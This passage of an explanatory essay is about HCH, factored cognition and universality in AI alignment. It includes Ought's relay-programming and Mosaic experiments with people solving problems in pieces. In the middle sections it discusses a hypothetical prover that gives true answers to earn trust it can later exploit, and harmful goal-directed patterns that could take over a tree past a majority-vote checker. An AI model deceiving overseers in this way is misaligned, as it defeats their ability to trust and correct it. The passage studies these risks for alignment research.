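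Nothing in the program explains what any row means. The track record of entry (0, 0) could be enough to convince the tree that it is a good forecast. But the other entries may also contain knowledge, and the tree can't use that knowledge without working out what the rows mean. There is a mathematical argument for why the method should work, but Christiano doesn't think the tree can count on finding it, because that could be much harder than finding f, and other successful methods may have no such argument.

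His proposed solution relies on a preference for simple explanations. Under the right reading of the rows, the single hypothesis that the real world tends to fit tables with large determinants explains both why the constraints make sense and why the forecasts are good, whereas under a wrong reading these would be two separate coincidences. He calls this discussion "pretty speculative". It describes what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude but doesn't explain how people in ten-minute sessions would search through the possible readings, which factored cognition would require.

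In the fourth case, f designs a new reasoning method, g, and uses it with little testing. People would trust g because they trust f, and f has reasons for expecting g to work. A tree that knows everything f knows would also know those reasons, and could use them as a starting point for understanding g. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case, but much more worried about opaque methods that simply work.

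### The small blow-up

The tree is practical only if matching a computation doesn't take vastly more resources than running it. When Christiano applied universality to HCH, he assumed what he called a small blow-up, meaning that with a budget of kN, HCH dominates any computation it could simulate with a budget of N. He described his goal in similar terms under *Towards formalizing universality*, with k as a constant greater than 1.

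If k is 10, overseeing a computation that takes a million sessions to simulate would take 10 million sessions, and the ratio would stay at ten however large the computation became. If the number of sessions needed for oversight grew as N² instead, overseeing the same computation would take a trillion sessions, and the ratio would increase with the computation's size.

No one has proved that HCH is ascription universal, even with a large blow-up. The complexity results don't prove it, since they show only that a tree can run a program and get its output. A proof would also need to specify precisely which ascriptions are reasonable and what the people in the tree do, but Christiano's definition leaves both informal.

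### Ramanujan

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (Zhu, 2019) applies the idea to the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them unlike anything his contemporaries had seen, and said that some of his ideas came to him in visions. Zhu reasoned that if HCH is universal, it should dominate an AI theorem-prover that thinks as Ramanujan did. He accepted that people can check such results by explicit steps, as mathematicians have done for most of Ramanujan's, but he saw no reason to think that explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions that led to the results.

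One of his examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is at least 50 and at most 500. The task is to find n and a house number x such that the numbers below x have the same sum as those above it. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a fraction nested inside a fraction without end, which solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said that he knew at once the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to his mind.

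In this instance the insight does break down into steps. Setting the two sums equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and rearranging gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation, y² − 2z² = 1, whose solutions come from the continued fraction for √2:

1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

Cutting the continued fraction off at successive points gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The fraction 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the required range.

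A participant in the discussion of Zhu's question argued from this that stories of Ramanujan's inexplicable flashes are exaggerated, since an experienced number theorist could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute. Bruce Berndt, who proved the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, was also convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step. On this view, a system that can imitate today's best mathematicians should be able to imitate Ramanujan. But this is a weak defence of a tree of ordinary thinkers, because the number theorist is quick only after years of working with such equations. A worker without that background might never think of Pell's equation, even though each step is easy to follow afterwards.

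A second route is to reverse-engineer the prover. The computer engineer Wei Dai guessed in reply to Zhu that HCH would have to work out how and why the prover succeeds and then reason in the same way. He found this plausible, but thought that understanding an opaque program and developing the theory to explain it could easily take a super-linear budget, one that grows faster than in proportion to N. It could even take a super-polynomial budget, which eventually outgrows every fixed power of N. An example is N to the power log₂N, which is about 10¹²⁰ for a million sessions. Dai also saw a threat to the wider plan. If an overseer had to understand everything in the model it was training, training would amount to programming the model by hand, and developers with fewer scruples would have faster methods.

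When Dai raised the matter again, Christiano offered a third route, which is to trust the prover's record. A universal reasoner may use an intuition "because it works". If the prover's past claims have survived checking, a worker can ask how often it has been right and rely on it accordingly, without knowing how it thinks. The tree needs to know the facts the prover knows, which is less than knowing everything the prover does. Christiano compared this to linear regression, a method of fitting a straight line to data. Regression probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, although running it is much easier than choosing the line by hand.

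This answers part of Dai's objection, because a good record can take little work to check. It doesn't help when the prover's intuitions also imply facts that nobody can check, so in those cases Dai's doubts about how much work is needed still apply.

### True answers that earn trust

A good record supports at least two hypotheses: that the prover's statements are true, and that they are true only when someone can check them. Both predict the same record, so more successes can't favour one over the other. If the first hypothesis starts out nine times as likely as the second, it will still be nine times as likely after a million correct theorems.

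Dai worried that the second hypothesis could end up with a probability of nearly 50%, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies on such judgements repeatedly. Christiano questioned the figure and said that being wrong only on uncheckable questions would probably not be catastrophic in itself. He thought the serious danger was a prover with its own goals that gives true answers to earn trust it will later exploit. Its record would look exactly like an honest prover's. To dominate it, the tree would have to know about the plan, which appears nowhere in the answers. He called this one of the big open questions about whether universality is possible.

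### Goal-directed reasoning inside HCH

The same danger could arise within the tree, even if everyone in it means well. According to Alignment Newsletter, Christiano considered what might happen in a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people. Some messages lead their readers to write similar messages, and in a tree that large, the ones that spread best could become common whether or not they help answer the question. Shah expects this kind of natural selection among ideas to be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans. The selection could produce patterns of messages that together pursue a goal no single worker has.

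As protection, Christiano proposes having the tree check its own work. A second process, Filter, takes the full transcript of a computation and asks for the best argument that something in it is problematic, then asks whether to reject the transcript in light of that argument. It runs this check three times and follows the majority. The workers who answer Filter's questions also form a tree, and Filter checks their work in the same way. If a transcript fails, the tree returns a special symbol instead of an answer.

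The scheme depends on universality. A harmful pattern that is trying to take over the tree knows, in Christiano's sense, why the attempt could succeed. A checker that dominates the pattern also knows this, so it can reject the transcript. The small blow-up keeps the checker practical to run.

Shah gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose any computation with budget n has a probability ε of turning harmful. The checker needs a budget of kn, so its risk is about kε. A harmful result gets through only if at least two of three checks fail, with a probability of around k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 10, this is one in 10 billion. Voting works better here than for most of the tree's questions because the answer is only yes or no.

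But the estimate treats failures as independent of one another and of the question. If a question reliably misleads the workers, all three checks could fail together. The hope is that a harmful pattern can control only a small part of the computation at a time, and that a tree too small to host the pattern can examine that part. Shah wrote that he didn't understand this part of the proposal well and wanted a concrete example of such a pattern. A commenter replying to Dai under Zhu's question suggested a more cautious filter, rejecting any computation that the tree can't understand within kN steps. This filter wouldn't require the tree to be universal, but it would reject every good idea that takes longer than that to understand.

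## Arguments from human thought and organisations

Theory does not settle how well real people would work in a tree. Supporters and critics of HCH have mostly based their arguments about this on experience of how individuals learn and how organisations run.

Christiano gave one of the few concrete estimates. A commenter on his definition of HCH asked him for the hardest problem he could imagine a tree solving if it had ten levels and each person could think for one day and ask ten questions of the level below. He answered that it depends on the person, but guessed that such a tree could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", provided its members can use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people weren't so optimistic.

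By the usual count, this tree has 1,111,111,111 people, who do about 3 million years of thinking between them. That is as much labour as 12,000 people thinking every day for the roughly 250 years between Newton's first work on calculus and general relativity. If the tree fails, lack of labour is unlikely to be the reason.

The commenter objected that one day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe a typical day at different levels of the tree. The question is fair, because someone near the top would have a few hours to understand an answer about curved spacetime and decide what to ask next.

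The time needed also depends on whether people can ask their questions in parallel. The tree finishes in about ten days if everyone sends out all ten questions at once, but it takes about 3 million years if each question depends on the answer to the previous one. HCH avoids this delay only because its answers arrive instantly.

### Short lives and long ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar objection in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies. He imagined agents who live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening, and asked how a system of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This method trains neural networks using information about how the slope of the network's error changes, without writing out the full table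 of second derivatives (the Hessian). Yudkowsky chose it because it has no simple metaphor. Comparing a second derivative to acceleration gives a beginner some idea of it, but he doubted that any such comparison could teach someone without calculus to use Hessian-free optimisation in a design.

The agents could still act as parts of a computer that runs a more intelligent program. Yudkowsky compared this to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. He didn't count it as a solution, because the intelligence would come from the program and the agents' good intentions wouldn't influence what it did. He called such a system a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. The person doesn't understand the messages, so they can't use them to order the food they like.

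Christiano accepted that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole, and that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they want. But he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each had little time. In his view, systems become harmful when something inside them optimises for the wrong thing, so the task is to combine agents in ways that add ability without adding such optimisation. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can divide cognitive work, and he wanted to settle this by experiment.

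Christiano saw a good chance that people with moderate training could split a task like Yudkowsky's into tiny pieces without acting as "human transistors". If they could, he expected good demonstrations within one or two years. These hadn't appeared when a reader asked about them two years later. Christiano reported reasonable progress on some easier physics problems, but much slower progress than he had hoped.

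How pessimistic one should be depends heavily on session length. Another participant in the discussion doubted that a tree could safely do a year's worth of a first-rate scientist's reasoning, for instance on how to copy a human mind into a computer. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. He could imagine them falling short on problems that need unusual creativity or concepts that people handle by intuition, or if each scientist received less than 100 bits of input, about a dozen letters. Otherwise he thought much of the work could be divided, since different people can pursue different approaches or compare a hypothesis with different observations.

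The participant conceded the point for week-long sessions but not for sessions of a few minutes. Ten million scientists with ten minutes each have about 40,000 times as much working time as one scientist with a 40-hour week, but the participant still didn't think they could replace that scientist without becoming transistors, because catching up takes too long. Newcomers who need two days to absorb what others have found have three days of a working week left to add something, whereas a newcomer with ten minutes runs out of time before contributing anything. Someone else in the discussion worried that on hard scientific problems catching up might take even the whole week.

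Christiano answered that the knowledge could be divided as well as the work. One person could be responsible for constraint A and another for constraint B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies both A and B" without knowing either in detail. He argued that anything people can formalise, including calculus, can be spread across many people working in short sessions. Intuition would then only be a faster way to reach conclusions that people could also reach by following the formal rules.

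This is persuasive for checking a derivation, where each line follows from earlier ones by a rule, but less so for deciding which derivation to attempt. The formal rules of calculus allow infinitely many next steps, and fluency largely means knowing which few are worth taking.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* argues that enough time can make up for a lack of ability. Zhu assumes that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. He also assumes that someone with an IQ of 160 could make as much progress in 100 years as the first person makes in one, and that the same holds for 140 compared with 160 and for 120 compared with 140. A person with an IQ of 120 would then need

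2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

A tree could easily supply this much thinking. If each person worked for a day and asked ten questions, 13 levels would be enough, only three more than in Christiano's example. But Zhu's argument is about a single thinker who remembers two billion years of work, so it doesn't address Yudkowsky's worry about people who each start the day knowing no maths beyond arithmetic. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90, working for one day each, would ever invent the wheel.

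### Skills that people can't write down

Some knowledge is hard to divide because the people who have it can't state it. A translator who has read thousands of sentences in two languages can tell at once that a phrase is wrong, often without knowing a rule that explains why. Dai pointed out that such a skill may work only on the kind of input the person learned it from. If a tree gives each worker only two words of a sentence, even excellent translators can't use the skill.

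Christiano accepted that the tree loses this ability and would have to learn it again from data. For him, the important question was whether people who had never learned the skill could work out a good way to acquire it. According to Zhu, Christiano thought a tree might at some point have to rely on the statistical regularity that one thing commonly leads to another, without breaking it down further. Zhu saw less difficulty with Go, where a tree can search through moves, or with images, where workers can look at separate visual features.

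Learning from data in this way could recover the skill, but it might require a large statistical model that none of the workers understands. The tree would have the same problem with this model that Yudkowsky saw in the Turing machine. Christiano hoped the workers could at least check whether the model was doing anything besides predicting, but that again depends on whether they can split the checking into pieces.

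Other knowledge comes to mind only when something prompts it. A programmer may assume that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac until a file path on the screen reminds them of an exception. People also prompt each other in meetings, as when one suggests an idea and a colleague remembers trying it last week. A critic of factored cognition compared it to a meeting where each person presents a report and then leaves the room, so they can't add anything important they would have thought of later.

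In strong HCH, a worker can return to someone whose session has ended, but must first suspect that the person knows something relevant. Thousands of workers in a tree could look for exceptions to every claim, but this would take a great deal of work and would still miss exceptions that a person notices only when considering two distant parts of the problem together.

### Insight

Scientists sometimes solve a problem with an idea whose origin they can't explain. Christiano suggested that a tree could find such ideas by search, with many workers proposing solutions and others evaluating them. If one proposal in a million contains the right idea, ten million proposals should contain it about ten times. Recognising a good idea may be much easier than having it, as with Ramanujan's results.

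The number of proposals workers need depends on whether they can recognise partial progress. Suppose a solution needs five ideas in a row, and each proposal has a one-in-a-million chance of being the right next idea. Workers need about five million proposals on average if they can tell when they have found each idea, but about 10³⁰ if they can tell only when all five are in place.

A large search also turns up bad ideas that look good. Among millions of proposals, a few may convince the evaluators because of some weakness in how they judge, and the more proposals the tree generates, the more persuasive the most misleading ones will be. Christiano saw this risk and thought the question was whether a tree can evaluate proposals securely. He hoped evaluation would be easier than invention, so that the problem would get easier from one level to the next instead of recurring unchanged.

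### Finding the right split

People usually picture HCH as gaining whatever a person would gain from thinking for a very long time. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked where this idea came from, since he saw no reason to expect it. Cotra replied with the example of choosing where to buy a house. A buyer may be open to hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and care about dozens of features such as safety and price. With a long time to decide, the buyer would go through them all. The buyer could instead send many clones to look at one feature of one neighbourhood each, have other clones combine the reports, and eliminate neighbourhoods through pairwise comparisons until one is left.

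For 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each and 30 features, this takes 180,000 small inspections and 5,999 comparisons. The jobs are easy to assign because the buyer can list the features in advance. Wentworth responded that the example assumes problems can be factored. Cotra agreed, at least for the problem she cared about, judging how good an AI system's proposed action is.

Christiano had the same comparison with long thinking in mind, but only "if all goes well", and he noted that nobody quite knows what it would mean for a person to think for 10,000 years. Shah saw the comparison mainly as an aid to intuition. He thought it would be enough for safety if a large team of non-expert copies could be as capable as an expert.

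Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of essays on factored cognition, tried to identify exactly what a tree would lack. He began with mental arithmetic. Most people who multiply 12 by 17 don't see the answer at once. They work out 10 × 17 = 170 and 2 × 17 = 34, then add the two to get 204. Harth concluded that ordinary thinking already consists largely of posing and answering smaller questions. He then compared a worker at the top of an HCH tree, who has one hour, with one person who thinks for a hundred years. Both divide the problem, so the difference must lie elsewhere.

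One difference Harth found between a long-lived thinker and the worker at the top of the tree is how often each can alternate between asking and answering. The thinker can go through millions of questions, each shaped by the answers so far, but the worker can ask only as many as fit into an hour. The answers the worker receives may be far better, since a whole branch of the tree produces each one. Harth used a simple model to compare the two advantages.

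A question has a difficulty d, and a thinker solves it when their progress y reaches d. How much does one answer add to y? If it always added a fixed share of d, any problem would take the same number of questions, however hard it was. Harth rejected this after comparing a textbook exercise on complex numbers with Goldbach's conjecture, the famous unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. One good question nearly solves the exercise, while one question about prime numbers hardly brings the conjecture closer. He found it more plausible that an answer adds a share c of the progress already made, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. If progress starts at 1, then after t answers it is

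y = (1 + c)ᵗ.

Suppose the worker at the top has one hour, asks 20 questions, and increases progress by half with each answer. The worker finishes with 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times the initial progress. Suppose the long-lived thinker gains only a thousandth as much per question, so each answer adds 0.05%. At ten seconds per question, the thinker needs about 16,200 questions, or 45 hours, to catch up. The thinker can then multiply progress by 3,300 again in another 45 hours, while the worker has to stop after the first hour.

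A worker could get around the limit on questions by writing down what they have learned after 20 answers and asking a fresh worker to continue from the notes. In Ought's preferred design, a new worker takes over after every answer. The alternation can then continue for as long as new workers keep taking over, provided the notes convey the understanding as well as the facts.

Harth doubted that they can, and counted this as a second difference. Workers can communicate only through text. A branch may spend 1,000 hours on a question, but the worker who asked it gets a short answer, not the experience gained in those hours. A worker two levels down may discover something that matters more for the main problem than the question they received, and leave it out because nobody asked about it.

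A supporter can reply that a worker may always ask how best to approach the problem, so the tree can help divide it too. Harth thought this helps less than it seems to. A chess player has to study several lines of play before realising that the opponent's bishop is the key to the position, and couldn't have known to ask about it earlier. To get useful advice halfway through, the worker must also explain everything learned so far. In his own essays, Harth had answered two early subquestions before he could tell that they were the wrong ones to ask. When he got stuck, he usually needed a new way to approach the problem, and he suspected that finding how to divide a problem may be most of the work of solving it.

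He tentatively concluded that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent unless it used brute force, and he thought that strong HCH would fix only the loss of context. He gave 85% odds that Ought would not show people who didn't know a subject, each working for at most 30 minutes, solving the equivalent of the hardest exercise in a textbook on it. Before writing the essays he would have said 50 to 60%. One person who replied agreed that a small group probably couldn't do this without further tricks, such as automating or reusing common steps, but thought amplification might still work. On that view, a failed demonstration would be only weak evidence against it, because a tree built by training could be vastly larger than any experiment with people.

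### Trees and bureaucracies

In 2022 Wentworth published a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions, which he called a rant, and renamed HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" in it. He wrote that anyone who has worked for a company with more than a dozen people knows that humans are bad at dividing up cognitive problems. He thought bureaucracies fail mainly because coordination is scarce and because it is hard to design the points where one person's work meets another's. He didn't blame selfishness, since he thought most people in bureaucracies are decent and try to help.

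In one of his examples, a business owner who knows what the business needs works with a lawyer who knows the law. Together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law. He had seen the same problem with product designers and programmers. Companies would gain a great deal from a general solution, but none has found one.

An engineer with similar doubts described teams of about ten people who designed complicated devices. They had to explain things to each other constantly, because the easiest way to solve a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm, and the easiest way to solve a problem with a chip might be to find out that the customer needed something else. The engineer thought a project would have collapsed if the ten people had been replaced with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time on it.

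Organisations also provide evidence for factored cognition. Chip factories contain billions of components, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than anyone could master. One commenter observed that start-ups sold for over $100 million almost always have more than 100 employees. Wentworth answered that 100 people get more done than one in the same time. Factored cognition has the harder requirement that no individual does a large part of the thinking. He agreed that production lines and competitive markets divide many problems well. But a plan to make AI safe by dividing every problem fails if even one essential subproblem can't be divided.

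This last argument applies to the strong form of the factored cognition hypothesis. It has little force against the modest form, which doesn't require every problem to be broken into parts.

Dai, though sceptical of HCH himself, thought that Wentworth had generalised too quickly from companies to HCH trees. The members of HCH share one set of values and cost nothing, while people in a real organisation have different interests, even if most consciously try to help, and their time is expensive. In economic theory, conflicting interests cause much of the waste in organisations, so that waste should disappear when everyone wants the same thing.

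Wentworth replied that coordination is also a problem of information. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who seemed to share a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. Another participant described a shared house whose members spent hours each week during the COVID-19 pandemic negotiating which risks to allow. They then agreed to pay the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. The system relied on honesty and the housemates trusted each other, but it still saved them a lot of negotiation because nobody had known how much a risk mattered to the others.

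Dai didn't dispute the story, but pointed out that working out other people's costs only takes labour, which HCH has without limit. This is a good answer where more workers can do the missing work. It is weaker for the contract, because the owner still has to explain what the business needs and read the lawyer's questions within one short session, and extra workers elsewhere in the tree don't lengthen that session.

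Wentworth shared Christiano's worry that the messages that spread best may crowd out the useful ones, even among well-meaning workers. A worker deep in the tree might ignore the question and send up an alarming report about something else that the person at the top supposedly needs to know urgently. People also tend to leave out evidence against their own answers without meaning to, and answers without that evidence may spread further.

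Shah added other differences between trees and companies. Copies of one model have less reason than employees to engage in office politics. A tree's designers can work out an elaborate set of procedures once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. After 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the result would approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) agents, which might use methods that no organisation has tried.

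Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but said that if so much depended on it, testing it with people should be a high priority. He rejected the argument from size because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He expected a small team of copies of himself to do much better than he could alone, but said the tree, HCH, "seems like a really terrible way to organize those copies." He pictured them instead working together in person and exchanging ideas on forums, with rewards for solving problems.

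Both sides expect copies to be useful but disagree about how much the copies need to share. Dai and Shah have identified ways companies fail that a tree could avoid. But a common goal and free labour don't help a worker who can't understand enough of the problem in one session to see which part to delegate.

### Christiano's later position

Wentworth recalled that when he asked Christiano in 2019 what he would do if Ought's experiments failed, Christiano said he would go back to more foundational research. Wentworth wrote that by 2022 Christiano had basically done so.

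In 2023, after OpenAI announced a large project on aligning very capable AI, Dai asked what had happened to amplification and debate. Christiano answered that neither was likely to scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, which he was working on. One obstacle is that a long argument can contain a mistake that nobody can find. But he saw little sign yet that this would cause trouble in practice for systems that are only modestly superhuman.

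He also separated two reasons for dividing tasks. The argument that amplification works correctly depends on HCH giving good answers. OpenAI's approach, as he understood it, didn't depend on that. It trains AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems, and its safety depends on whether a team of weaker systems can catch the tricks of a stronger one. Dai asked for positive arguments that HCH would be good, since human reasoning is generally unreliable and overconfident.

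Christiano still valued the division of tasks itself. He believed it was part of the default approach to alignment at all the leading laboratories, and his main regret was having tried it too early, with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. He also preferred to have people and their AI helpers judge a proposed action before anyone carried it out, and thought this had few drawbacks in most areas at the time. The drawbacks would grow if AI systems came to know things about the consequences of their actions that their overseers didn't, and he warned that this could happen quickly.

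## Ought's experiments in solving problems in pieces

Much of the disagreement over HCH is about how much people lose when they have to hand a problem over every few minutes. Researchers can study this without any AI, and in 2017 Buck Shlegeris, later one of Christiano's co-authors, suggested doing so with a game called "relay programming". A game master emails a hard programming problem to the first player, who has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive. New players keep taking over until someone solves the problem.

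Shlegeris took his example from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually call for a short computer program. The puzzle asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes, counting itself. The digits of 41063625 (345³), for example, form three cubes, the other two being 56623104 (384³) and 66430125 (405³). Shlegeris didn't know how to solve the puzzle and didn't expect to get far in ten minutes, but he was 75% confident that he could do it in five hours.

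He imagined the team keeping a list of tasks at the top of the email. A first player who thought of three approaches could add a task for each, to investigate it and summarise how promising it looks, and a fourth task to read the summaries and pursue the best approach. If that approach failed, the player working on it would write down what had happened and go back to the summaries. If the list ran out and nobody knew how to go on, the next player would sum up the lessons so far and try something new. A chain of people can explore several branches of a problem this way, but only one at a time.

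Shlegeris wanted to know how much the ten-minute limit would slow people down and how the slowdown would change with the length of a turn. He thought turns of ten seconds would make the game impossible and turns of two weeks would make it much easier. He expected the limit to slow him by less than a factor of two when building the front end of a web application, which often consists of small jobs in an obvious order. He thought it would probably be impossible to produce a good translation of a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French in ten-minute turns, with the internet but no translation tools, however many copies of himself took part. He admitted this was an unfair example, because the translation would take him a long time even without the time limit.

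### Relay

Ought ran the game from September to November 2018. Ben Goldhaber led the project and built an app for it, also called Relay. Players shared a Google document for notes and an editor for writing and running code. The first player saw only the problem. After ten minutes the next player, who had seen none of the earlier work, took over the notes and the code. Ought didn't require players to split the problem into questions, because it wanted to see which strategies they would come up with when they didn't have to work in a tree. Project Euler checks answers automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a chain of players had succeeded.

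One of the simpler Project Euler problems asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six: 4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1. For 100 there are about 190 million, so players need a rule. Let p(n, k) be the number of ways to write n as a sum of numbers no larger than k, counting n by itself if it is small enough. Every such sum either contains k or doesn't, so

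p(n, k) = p(n − k, k) + p(n, k − 1).

This line would make an excellent handover. The next player can turn it into code without thinking about the original problem, and the player after that can check that the program gives seven for p(5, 5), counting the six sums above and 5 itself. But finding the line takes some mathematical insight, so a player might spend nine minutes looking for it and have only one left to explain it.

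The organisers estimated that the problems would take one player working alone 20 to 90 minutes, and they expected the relay to be much slower. Players started 40 problems and solved four. At the end of 2018, Ought counted 98 users, 281 turns and about 47 hours of work. A 2020 count gives 103 programmers and 48 hours.

Fifteen of the 40 problems got fewer than five ten-minute turns, or less than 50 minutes of work each. The average was seven turns, or 70 minutes, which is within the range the organisers expected one person to need. Many chains may therefore have failed only because no one continued them, so the success rate of one in ten is weak evidence of how many problems a relay could solve if it kept going.

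Four of the chains show how differently the game could go:

| Problem | Turns | Time at ten minutes a turn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 70 minutes | Much progress, not solved |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Not solved |

Prize Strings suits a relay well. A school records each day whether a child is on time, absent or late, and gives a prize to any child who is never absent three days running and is late at most once. Players have to count the 30-day records that earn a prize. A program only needs to track whether the child has already been late and how many days in a row the child has just missed. This gives six possible situations, so the program updates six counts from one day to the next. A player can explain this method in a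 few sentences, and it is easy to check against the four-day case, where 43 of the 81 possible records earn a prize.

A Scoop of Blancmange requires an area to eight decimal places, and the chain got every digit right except the last. Project Euler doesn't give partial credit, so the attempt counts as a failure. But the players had evidently understood the problem and found a working method, which is most of what a test of divided thinking should measure.

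### The chain of 41

The longest chain worked on Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The task is to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that are both. A program can do this by extending numbers one digit at a time and using ten yes-or-no marks to record which digits have appeared.

The players made substantial progress, but one line of their code marked the first digit of each number as absent instead of present. The error was still there when the 41st player finished, and it probably kept the team from getting the answer. The code had become long and the problem was complicated, so ten minutes wasn't enough for a newcomer to understand both and find the faulty line.

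A small test might have exposed the error. Only one ten-digit number, 9876543210, is both pandigital and a step number. A program with this error never records the 9, so it would find none. A player who understood the problem could work out the ten-digit answer by hand and leave it as a check for later players.

The chain also shows why a long relay is fragile. If each player has a 2% chance of adding a mistake that nobody later finds, a chain of 41 players has only about a 44% chance (0.98⁴¹) of avoiding such mistakes. Voting is harder to add at each turn than it is for a yes-or-no question in a tree, because three players given the same half-finished program will write three different continuations. According to Ought, it was hard for Goldhaber's players to be confident that strangers earlier in the chain hadn't introduced bugs, and sometimes they had.

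### How much slower was the relay?

Ought published the time players had spent on ten of the 40 problems. It cautioned against comparing this directly with the time one person would need, because most of the problems were still unsolved and would have taken the relay longer.

Players worked for about 47 hours and solved four problems, or nearly 12 hours per solution. That is roughly 8 to 35 times the 20 to 90 minutes that the organisers expected one person to need. This overstates the time a relay needs, because it counts the work on unfinished chains as worthless even where the next few players might have found the answer. Looking only at the successes would make the relay seem too efficient, because chains were more likely to succeed on problems that suited them. Prize Strings, for example, took 30 minutes, no longer than one person might have needed. On some problems a relay of beginners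 may never finish.

Nobody timed comparable programmers working alone on the same problems, so the organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" for Project Euler problems.

### What helped the next player

The players' experience bears on Harth's doubt that notes can carry understanding from one worker to the next. One player compared taking over a problem to returning to their own project after a break, which took extra time and effort without good notes on what they had tried and what to do next. On some problems, they quickly understood the work so far and could add to it. On others, they found a ten-page document listing everything earlier players had tried, with no clear next step, and in a few cases they needed the full ten minutes just to read it.

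This player made the most progress when someone had left a specific job to do. On a problem about prime numbers, for instance, the team needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. A programmer can write such a test in ten minutes without knowing the rest of the problem. Finding a bug is much harder to hand over, because it often requires understanding both the problem and the code.

The best relay turns looked much like nodes in a tree. A previous player had found and described a self-contained piece, and the next player only had to complete it. But someone still had to understand the whole problem well enough to find that piece within the same ten-minute limit.

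Players developed some conventions for this on their own. They used square brackets and crossed-out text to show newcomers which notes to read and which to skip. In one chain, on a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, several players used their turns to tidy the notes and write down next steps. Ought picked out three strategies that seemed to help:

- Use part of each turn to prepare the next one, for example by restating the problem in simpler terms and reducing what the next player has to read.
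- Write tests that show whether the solution to a smaller part is correct.
- Keep a list of tasks that separates good next steps from tasks that someone still needs to make more concrete.

All three reduce what a player can achieve in their own turn. Players tended to need several turns to accept this, since a good programmer's first impulse is to push the solution as far as possible. A reader of the results later suggested that one player in every few should only organise the material. If every third turn went to this, the same amount of programming would take 50% more turns, but some problems that no newcomer could otherwise understand in time might become solvable. The player who described the ten-page document recalled that at least one team had the same idea and wrote it in its notes.

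Goldhaber drew two lessons about design. Software for this kind of work should let people hide details, so that the next person sees only what they need. Anyone splitting a problem should first decide what each part must return, because this makes the job clearer for the person doing it and the results easier to combine. He didn't think the experiment had revealed much about factored cognition in general. The groups had found the problems hard, but this could have been because of the choice of problems, the mix of people or the software.

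Most players took part only a few times, so they had little chance to learn from experience. By the end of 2018, Ought was trying smaller, more stable teams, but it later decided not to continue with Relay.

### Mosaic

Relay players could see everything earlier players had left behind. In Ought's other app, Mosaic, each person saw one node of a tree, with its question and any answers returned from the nodes below it.

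By mid-2018, Ought had tried Mosaic only informally, with one person working through a whole tree. Someone who splits a question and then answers the parts still remembers what the parts are for, so these trials can't show what happens when workers are isolated. Ought planned a small test with about five people and a human manager to hand out the work. Managing the tree by hand proved harder than expected, and the developer Zak Miller wrote a scheduler to do it. The scheduler kept two people from working on the same node at once, spread the effort evenly over the main questions and made sure that subquestions were answered before anyone returned to the node they came from.

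In the last two months of 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online. Each had between seven and ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, so they knew the research well. Together they spent about 50 hours, including some time discussing strategy. In six of the seven sessions they worked on reading questions from the SAT, the American university entrance exam, in which students read a passage and choose the best of several answers. Every session but the last had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per node.

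These questions are easy for an educated adult, but the time limit makes them much harder. Someone reading 240 words a minute gets through 360 words in a 90-second session, too few to finish an SAT passage, which at the time usually had at least 500. Suppose the question is why a character turns down an invitation. The first worker might ask what each paragraph reveals about the character's feelings towards the host, and use the replies to eliminate answers. This works well if one paragraph mentions an old quarrel, but badly if the narrator is being ironic throughout, because each worker may report the literal meaning of one paragraph without anyone noticing the tone of the whole.

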